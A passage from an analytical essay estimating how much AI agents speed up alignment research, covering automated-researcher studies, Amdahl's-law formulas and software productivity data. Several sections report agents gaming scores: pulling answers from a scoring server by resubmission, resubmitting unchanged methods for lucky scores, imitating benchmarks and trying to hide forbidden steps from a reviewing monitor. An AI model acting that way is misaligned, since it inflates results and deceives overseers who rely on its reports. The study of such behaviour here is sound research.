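Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but harmed performance on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model makes before any training, and those guesses are much worse for code.

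The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. However, the method Wen and colleagues name had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the team apparently never tested the 0.97 method on that system.

The researchers suspect that they set up the trial badly, because they asked the larger model only for a one-word choice between A and B and never let it reason first. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* announced in its headline that the results had vanished in production, which is a little strong for one trial of one method. But this trial was the only one under working conditions, and it doesn't support the idea that the agents saved Anthropic any time training its own models.

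### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

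Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. If an agent changes one prediction, resubmits the set and sees the PGR go up, it has learned the right answer to that question. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and patching them led the agents to find new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on maths and code are better evidence of how well the methods work.

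### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten and tried to block many of these tricks. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would stop small open models from misbehaving in specific ways, such as lying under pressure.

Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel, repeating these steps for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising:

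1. The agent reads the survey and the scores so far, searches the web, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method. The system freezes the text before any results exist, so the agent can't invent a new justification afterwards.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and blocks any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a larger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
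5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see.

The score is the safety headroom closed, which is the fraction of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score that the model closes. A model that starts at 0.6 out of 1 and reaches 0.9 has closed 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, or 75%.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. With three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent can't do well by ignoring the hardest one.

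The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it believes to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
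| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
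| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks and target models differ. For each failure, the authors also picked the model with the most room to improve.

### What counts as a fix

A model can look safer because it has become worse at everything, so the study rejects methods that clearly damage general ability. It tests each trained model on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. A method fails if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's.

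This check misses fairly large losses. Each test has only 200 to 300 questions, so a score has to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before a method fails the check. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. A developer might refuse to ship a model that had lost ten points of instruction-following, in which case finding the fix sooner would not have helped.

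The choice of checks can greatly change the headline result. In a separate week-long run, agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48%, but its model also refused more harmless requests, and a check for such refusals rejected it. Without that check, the study could have reported a score more than twice as high for a less useful model.

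The authors also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. Each tests the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, which is good evidence that the agents did more than memorise the form of the tests.

A single held-out benchmark can still be misleading. In a side experiment, agents that optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark found a method that closed 71% of the headroom there and 69% on the held-out benchmark. The same method closed 2% and −12% of the headroom on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The main runs reduce this risk by scoring methods on several benchmarks together.

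The most open-ended test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to elicit bad behaviour from another over several turns of conversation. A judge rates the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on.

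However, methods with higher benchmark scores did not always do better in the audit. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant. On prompt injection, the winning method improved the audit score by 6.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the mid-leaderboard method.

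Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of these two failures, and they offer several explanations, including that the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. If the pattern holds generally, much of the improvement in leaderboard scores made little difference to behaviour. An estimate of research progress based on benchmark points would then be too high even for this verifiable task.

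### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

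The biggest problem with this comparison is that the researchers submitted written methods without ever seeing a score, while the agents could try a method, see what went wrong and try again. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They take them as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

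The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The human ideas had far less chance to benefit from luck, because there were only one to seven per failure.

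Averages make the human ideas look even weaker. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the headroom on deception over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. Clubic repeats this contrast and presents the 20% as what ordinary human effort achieves. But Anthropic also reports in its summary that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

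In the study's chart, the strongest human ideas on deception scored 51% and 68%. The agents' winning score of 82% is 1.2 times the higher score. The ratio would be 1.6 if only the 51% idea passed the check on general ability. Both ratios are far below the fourfold gap between the averages.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using the model's own honest answers as examples. This suggests that the agents' lead on deception came more from refining an idea than from having a better one.

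Dividing the researchers' eight hours by the agents' 6.4 would also be wrong. The eight hours were a limit the team set for a task that didn't include running anything. The 6.4 hours were how long five agents worked, or about 32 agent-hours. For two of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero, so the agents won as soon as they had a valid method that scored above zero.

The cost comparison is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, 32 agent-hours would cost about $130 and eight human hours $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the cost of graphics processors, but the gap is wide enough to make handing this kind of search to agents attractive.

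### Whether the agents needed human direction

The team also gave the agents human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one researcher's idea before trying anything else, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The results were about the same. On jailbreaks, the team also gave five agents five different human ideas. The search was more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods and the final score was no better.

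Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers. This conclusion applies only to guidance that gives an agent a first idea for how to raise a score people have already defined. In all 60 runs, people had chosen the failure, the target model, the benchmarks and the abilities to protect. Before admitting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the right behaviour.

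The agents in both groups also began with a survey of human research, so the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help at all, as the authors point out. The agents relied heavily on that research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique.

In the April study, by contrast, directions from people helped. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the problem, the model and the kind of direction all differed. The April directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all doing the same thing, whereas the August ones were complete proposals.

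Neither experiment varied the choice of problem or measure. To learn whether agents can make these choices without people, a study would have to give them a goal like "make this model safer", let them decide what to measure, and then find an independent way to judge the result. Finding one is difficult for the same reason that the task is fuzzy.

### Aligning a stronger model

The small open models in the main experiment are far weaker than the agents that trained them, but developers may want a current model to help align its more capable successor. In an early test of this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of aligning an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unfinished version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

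Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It used Petri audits to score all ten failures together. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the headroom. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closes 72%.

This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but the 65% comes from the kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures, and the authors warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

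The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio appears to compare amounts of training data, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

### Cheating in the August study

After each run, a monitor searched the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the model reviewing their plans. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the reported results came from a method that the monitor caught.

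The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models. In that case, people would have to spend more time checking results.

### Why both teams chose problems with a score

Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success, and says the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive further training, and some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate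 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and adds "well-characterized".

They also had good reasons for the choice, including safety. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice. Chen and colleagues reply that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This reduces the danger, but fallible people still choose the benchmarks, and AI models grade some of the answers. The other version of their paper draws the contrast more carefully, between evaluations that people specify in advance and open-ended human judgment.

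Wen and colleagues add that alignment has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers will have more time for the vaguer, riskier problems that need human judgment, even if AI can't help with those. This is a sound reason to automate verifiable work first.

The April team also hopes that agents will find weak-to-strong methods that work in general, which developers could then use to train agents for fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. That would make the narrow result much more important, but the methods the agents found carried over to new settings only some of the time.

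Both teams expect people's work to shift towards designing evaluations. Anthropic suggests that large numbers of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, though this is disputed. The hard part, it suggests, would then be making sure the experiments measure the right thing. The August study partly supports this, because its agents could raise almost any score they were given, and the value of the result depended on the benchmarks and checks. If evaluation design becomes the bottleneck, the overall speed of alignment research will depend largely on how fast people and AI can design evaluations, which neither study timed.

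### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* provides some independent evidence. It describes three experiments run by Arcadia Impact's alignment team. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a leaderboard, typically a couple of hundred over about 16 hours. The experiments show how agents similar to those in Anthropic's studies behave when the measure is worse. They aren't replications of those studies, because the tasks were different and no human researchers competed.

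In one run, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then questioned copies of the agents about what they were doing at various points. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance. These lapses didn't spoil the run, but the researcher hadn't noticed them.

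Another task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The measure was far too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and used them to find a better method. Arcadia considers this by far its most successful run, and the agents did much the same when the team repeated it.

This is evidence that agents can do more than improve a score that people give them. Designing a better test is part of the judgment that Anthropic's teams expected to leave to people. But the agents had a clear goal, and their reports became so hard to follow that the team struggled to verify the work.

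The agents did badly on the fuzziest task. Arcadia asked them to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. When Arcadia's researchers asked for good science, the agents still tried to raise their score.

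This is only weak evidence that AI helps less with fuzzy work. Arcadia had fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to treat the task as a game, and a poor judge would have made it hard for any agent to improve the post. A second run with a different model went much the same way, and the researcher dismissed it entirely. But when the team questioned copies of those agents, it found that they had done some useful work, such as collecting and analysing data from an alignment forum. Without a good way to measure the work, the people running the experiment had trouble telling how much research the agents had done, let alone how much time they had saved.

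## Working out the speedup of a whole project from its parts

An accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up coding and experiments can still be far from the speedup of the whole project. To work out the project's speedup, we also need to know what share of the project's time coding and experiments took before AI, and how AI changes the time spent on everything else.

### The formula

In a hypothetical example, a project takes 100 hours without AI. Verifiable tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, take 60 of those hours. Choosing the question, designing the study and interpreting the results take the other 40. If AI makes the verifiable tasks ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours. The speedup of the whole project is therefore 100 / 46, or about 2.17.

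The general formula is:

S = 1 / (f/s + (1 − f)/u)

S is the speedup of the whole project, f is the task share of the measured part (0.6 in the example), s is the speedup of that part (10), and u is the speedup of the rest (1). The terms f/s and (1 − f)/u are the time each part takes with AI, as a fraction of the project's original length. In the example they are 0.06 and 0.40.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Even if AI did the verifiable tasks instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed 2.5. Raising s from 10 to 100 saves 5.4 hours and brings the speedup to 2.46. Doing the other 40 hours of work 25% faster instead (u = 1.25) saves 8 hours and brings it to 2.63.

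AI can also slow down the rest of the work. Somebody has to read the agents' code, check their numbers and sort through results from experiments that nobody would have run by hand. If this increases the 40 hours to 50, u is 0.8, the project takes 56 hours and the speedup falls to 1.79.

A person making the estimate could instead count those ten extra hours as part of the verifiable work. Then s drops from 10 to 3.75, and the project still takes 56 hours. Either method works as long as the estimate includes the ten hours. A company leaves them out if it stops timing when the agent finishes and assumes that the rest of the project takes as long as before.

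A project with more than two parts needs one term for each part. Suppose the team spends 10 of the 60 verifiable hours waiting for a training run that AI can't shorten. The other 50 hours shrink to 5, so the project takes 5 + 10 + 40 = 55 hours, a speedup of 1.82.

### Averaging the speedups

An easy mistake is to take a weighted average of the two speedups, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. This is nearly three times the right answer and well above the ceiling of 2.5.

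A driver who covers 60 km at 100 km/h and 40 km at 10 km/h would make the same mistake by expecting to average 64 km/h. The trip takes 4.6 hours, 4 of them on the slow stretch, so the true average is about 22 km/h.

The average does give the right answer if the weights are shares of the time the project takes with AI. The verifiable tasks take 6 of the 46 hours, or 13%, and 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 1 = 2.17. So anyone working from a record of researchers' hours has to know whether the record dates from before or after the researchers started using AI.

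### When experiments can replace judgment

Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs its 40 hours of judgment however little time experiments take. That may be too pessimistic, because experiments can sometimes replace judgment. A team that can't decide which of five training methods to use could try all five instead of thinking about it for a week.

When one input can partly replace another, economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Here the value of the research would be E^0.6 × J^0.4, where E is the amount of experimental work and J is the amount of judgment. If AI lets the team do ten times as much experimental work in the same hours, the value rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or 3.98.

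To produce a result of the same value, the team would then need about 25 hours instead of 100. It would spend 10 of them on judgment and 15 on experiments, and those 15 would produce what used to take 150. This assumes that the team can cut its time on judgment by three quarters if it does two and a half times as much experimental work. That might be true when tuning a training method, but it is hard to believe when deciding whether a result from a small model will hold for a much more capable one.

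If experiments can replace judgment completely, the team skips the 40 hours and does 100 hours' worth of experiments in 10 hours, for a speedup of 10. The three assumptions give similar results while AI is only a little faster than people, but they diverge widely as it improves:

| Can experiments replace judgment? | Speedup of the whole at s = 10 | At s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (fixed proportions) | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
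| Partly (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.98 | 15.8 | None |
| Completely | 10 | 100 | None |

One formula covers all three rows when u is 1 and people can divide their time as they like:

S = [f × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The exponent depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. This elasticity is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for Cobb-Douglas (as a limit) and infinite when one kind can completely replace the other.

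Alignment research probably contains all three cases. Fixed proportions fit work in which an experiment has no value until someone interprets it. Complete replacement fits a search with a reliable score, where trying everything and keeping the best result works as well as choosing carefully what to try. Anthropic's August study came close to complete replacement once people had chosen the benchmarks, since starting the agents on researchers' ideas made no difference.

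Anthropic argues that research in general is closer to the search end. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so the company thinks progress depends mainly on how many experiments they can run and how fast. This argument applies to alignment research only where the feedback is as clear as it is in capabilities research.

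### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

There is little direct evidence on how far experiments can replace judgment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI speeds up its own development, and they found a closely related gap in the evidence on how easily researchers' labour and computing power for experiments can replace each other. The one attempt they cite to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

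They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest running the test with AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

A similar survey could ask research leads how much more they would achieve with extra experiments but no extra time to think about them. Asking about twice as many experiments wouldn't work well. In the 60/40 example, the right answer would be 1x under fixed proportions, 1.52x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6x under complete replacement, and no manager can tell 1.52 from 1.6. For ten times as many experiments, the answers would be 1x, 3.98x and 6.4x. (The last figure matches the mistaken average because, in this one case, the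 two kinds of work really do just add up.)

Records of what teams do would be better evidence than opinions. If experiments get ten times faster and a team still spends 40 hours on judgment for each finished project, that supports fixed proportions. If the team spends only 10 hours and its results hold up just as well, that supports Cobb-Douglas. Whether the results hold up as well is difficult to check, because someone has to judge their quality.

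Extra experiments may also bring diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that autonomous agents contribute to frontier research but make only the easy improvements. METR tested agents on a task where most of the easy improvements had already been made, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. As The Decoder reports, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from one of the latest records, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions.

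At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $10,000 would pay people for about four 1% improvements, though METR considers its estimate of human effort very uncertain. The task should suit agents well because it has a clear score, so the result is evidence against assuming that many cheap attempts can always substitute for knowing what to try.

### Where the saved time goes

A common reply to Amdahl's law is that once AI takes over people's engineering, they move to the work it can't do. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people can spend most of their time setting directions while Claude does the rest, so each person steers far more work than before.

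Researchers gain when AI frees up time for judgment, but the formula usually includes this gain already. Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. Without AI, they finish 20 projects and spend 800 hours on judgment. With AI, each project takes 46 hours, so they finish about 43 and spend about 1,740 hours on judgment. Their time on judgment rises by a factor of 2.17, which is the speedup from the formula, so adding a bonus for the time saved would count the same hours twice.

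The formula may even overstate the speedup, because it assumes that whoever saves time on engineering can use it for judgment. A team of three engineers and two researchers, each working 40 hours a week, has 120 hours for verifiable engineering tasks and 80 for judgment, which is enough for two projects. If AI cuts the engineering for two projects to 12 hours, the team still finishes only two a week, because the researchers have no more than 80 hours for judgment. If all five people could do both kinds of work equally well, they would finish more than four with AI.

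A real team will fall in between, depending on how many of its engineers can make good research decisions. Someone estimating the speedup of an organisation with specialised roles should therefore ask who saved the time as well as how much.

The formula leaves out one gain. A researcher might complete the same number of projects and use the 54 hours saved on each for conceptual research they previously had no time for. They would then spend 94 of every 100 hours on judgment or conceptual questions, up from 40. S doesn't include this, because it compares the time for the same project with and without AI. If the field is short of conceptual work, this shift could matter more than finishing projects sooner. But this gain is also limited, because those 40 hours can rise to at most 100, and the shift doesn't make any of them more productive. Whether AI also does that depends on the value of u,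 which needs separate evidence.

### Which hours to use as weights

The speedup of the whole project depends heavily on the share of time that verifiable tasks took. With s = 10 and u = 1, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.56 if that share was 40%, 2.17 if it was 60%, and 3.57 if it was 80%.

For the formula to compare research with and without AI, f has to come from hours worked before AI. In the example, a time sheet filled in today would show verifiable tasks taking 13% of the time, because AI has already shortened them. Putting 0.13 into the formula would give a speedup of 1.13 instead of 2.17. This mistake understates how much AI helps, and it gets easier to make as fewer people remember how they divided their time before AI.

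Today's hours are the right weights for estimating how much further a better model would speed up the project. If verifiable tasks now take only 6 of 46 hours, making them instantaneous would speed up the project by at most another 15%. A company could honestly report a large speedup so far and still expect little more from further improvements in coding.

Cunningham and colleagues weight each part of research by spending instead of hours. They split a company's research budget into human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents. A company that spends well will move money between these until another dollar buys the same progress in each. If computing power for experiments is then 30% of the budget, 1% more of that computing power increases the company's research effort by about 0.3%.

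Spending also includes costs that time sheets don't record. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. They point out that AI raises research output by less than it raises people's productivity, because labour is only one input. This difference matters less for alignment experiments on small models, like the 30-minute training runs in Anthropic's August study.

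Cunningham and colleagues note that when a company spends badly, its budget shows only what it believes is productive. Records of researchers' hours have the same weakness. If Wentworth is right that alignment researchers drift towards problems that give tangible results, those records will show a high f whether or not those problems matter most.

Suppose the field spends 80% of its time on verifiable tasks, but solving the problem would require a mix in which those tasks take only 30%. With s = 10 and u = 1, AI speeds up the field's current work by 3.57x and the work needed for a solution by 1.37x. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much sooner a solution would arrive. It can't be calculated from time sheets, as the first can, because nobody knows what mix of work a solution would take. People who disagree about the value of conceptual research will choose very different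 numbers for that mix.

### Software as a test case

Nobody has measured alignment research at every stage, from lines of code to reliable conclusions. Software development is easier to study because it leaves public records at most stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used these records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active exactly one year earlier. Choosing the comparison group from the same year would have risked including people who used AI privately. The study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that complete assigned tasks by themselves. Adding up the effects of all three gives these increases:

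| Stage | Output compared with using no AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3x |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Judged by lines of code alone, developers would appear to have become 17 times as productive.

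About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed flat or fell in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had no more attention to give. Release counts are therefore better evidence of a bottleneck in production than ratings or downloads are.

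The study fitted a model to the autocomplete data to measure how strongly the stages depend on each other. It found an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is much closer to fixed proportions than to Cobb-Douglas. If the same elasticity applied to the 60/40 research project, the speedup would be about 2.5 if people could move freely between the two kinds of work, but only about 1.4 if they had to spend as many hours on judgment as before.

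Those two figures are only illustrations. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and warn that results from software may not apply to other fields. They used autocomplete alone because it affects only the writing of code, so its effect is easy to trace through the later stages. But it is also the oldest and weakest of the three tools.

The study has other limits. Agents tend to write wordy code, which may explain part of the drop between lines and commits. The developers also chose when to adopt a tool, and may have done so when they were about to be busy. As a check, the researchers applied their method to Docker, a tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is far smaller than the agents' effect, but it suggests that some of the measured gain may not come from AI.

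Another dataset shows a large gap between AI's share of the code and the gain in output. *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If this had saved developers 29% of their coding time, they would code 1.41 times as fast. The study's published data page (2026) reports a resulting rise in code contributions of 3.6%.

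### Bottlenecks that move

The limiting stage can change as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues used their autocomplete model to predict the effect of the agents that developers supervise, and the predictions for files, commits and pull requests were far too low. These agents help directly with the later stages, so the gain depends on fewer human steps. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

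Anthropic has seen the same thing internally. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human code review became a new bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as an instance of Amdahl's law. Staff working with the models also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic responded to the first problem by having Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged, which is an attempt to raise u in the formula. The company tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But code review is one of the easier parts of the remaining work to automate, because bugs eventually cause failures that people can trace. There is no comparable record of badly chosen research questions on which to test an AI reviewer.

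In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, training an AI system requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The total compute needed is the sum of what the two processes use. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for most of the compute and becomes the bottleneck. They call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify.

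The 60/40 project behaves the same way. Before AI, making the verifiable tasks 1% faster makes the whole project about 0.6% faster. Once those tasks are ten times as fast, another 1% adds only 0.13%. A forecaster who measured the speedup early on and assumed the trend would continue would get a figure that is much too high.

The stall isn't inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of research taste among the reasons human labour might hold AI development back, along with shortages of data and computing power. But in a note METR (2026) published in July, two of them wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in capabilities. The ceiling of 2.5 in the example applies only while AI gives no help with judgment. If AI made the other 40 hours of work twice as fast, the project would take 26 hours,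 a speedup of 3.85.

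## Judging how far AI speeds up conceptual and judgment-heavy work

The speedup of a whole project depends partly on u, the speedup of the work outside the measured part. None of the headline figures measures u, so anyone who needs a value has to infer it from studies of particular kinds of judgment.

A study can show that AI helps little with some kind of work only if someone compares the work done with and without AI and can tell which is better. Otherwise, nobody knows how much AI helps. Setting u to 1 for lack of data assumes without evidence that AI doesn't help, even though it looks cautious.

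### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of agents on open-ended work. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's output. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

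They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, on alignment, is about whether researchers can break a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. Personas matter for safety because they affect how readily a model games its training. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate because the incoming data have changed.

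Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first hypotheses.

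They still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without any principle, and that the results didn't hold up when it expanded to ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text full of such words, which is close to circular. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method in a fair comparison, so the purpose of the approach was unclear.

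Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected most to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. It recommended a simpler detector instead, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. That detector scored 0.76 on artificial data but 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

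These are errors of judgment about what to test and what a result supports, and the agents' logs show how they came about. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and switched to something safer when the tests failed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

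AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started over with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that current models judge research better than they produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at judging them.

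### How much two cases can support

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and had their own answers in mind. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

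Some of these worries are easier to dismiss because Kirgis and colleagues published the full reviews, and the objections are specific enough that a blind reviewer would probably have raised most of them. The team also repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a better dataset, but it too ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, and it spent its whole model budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

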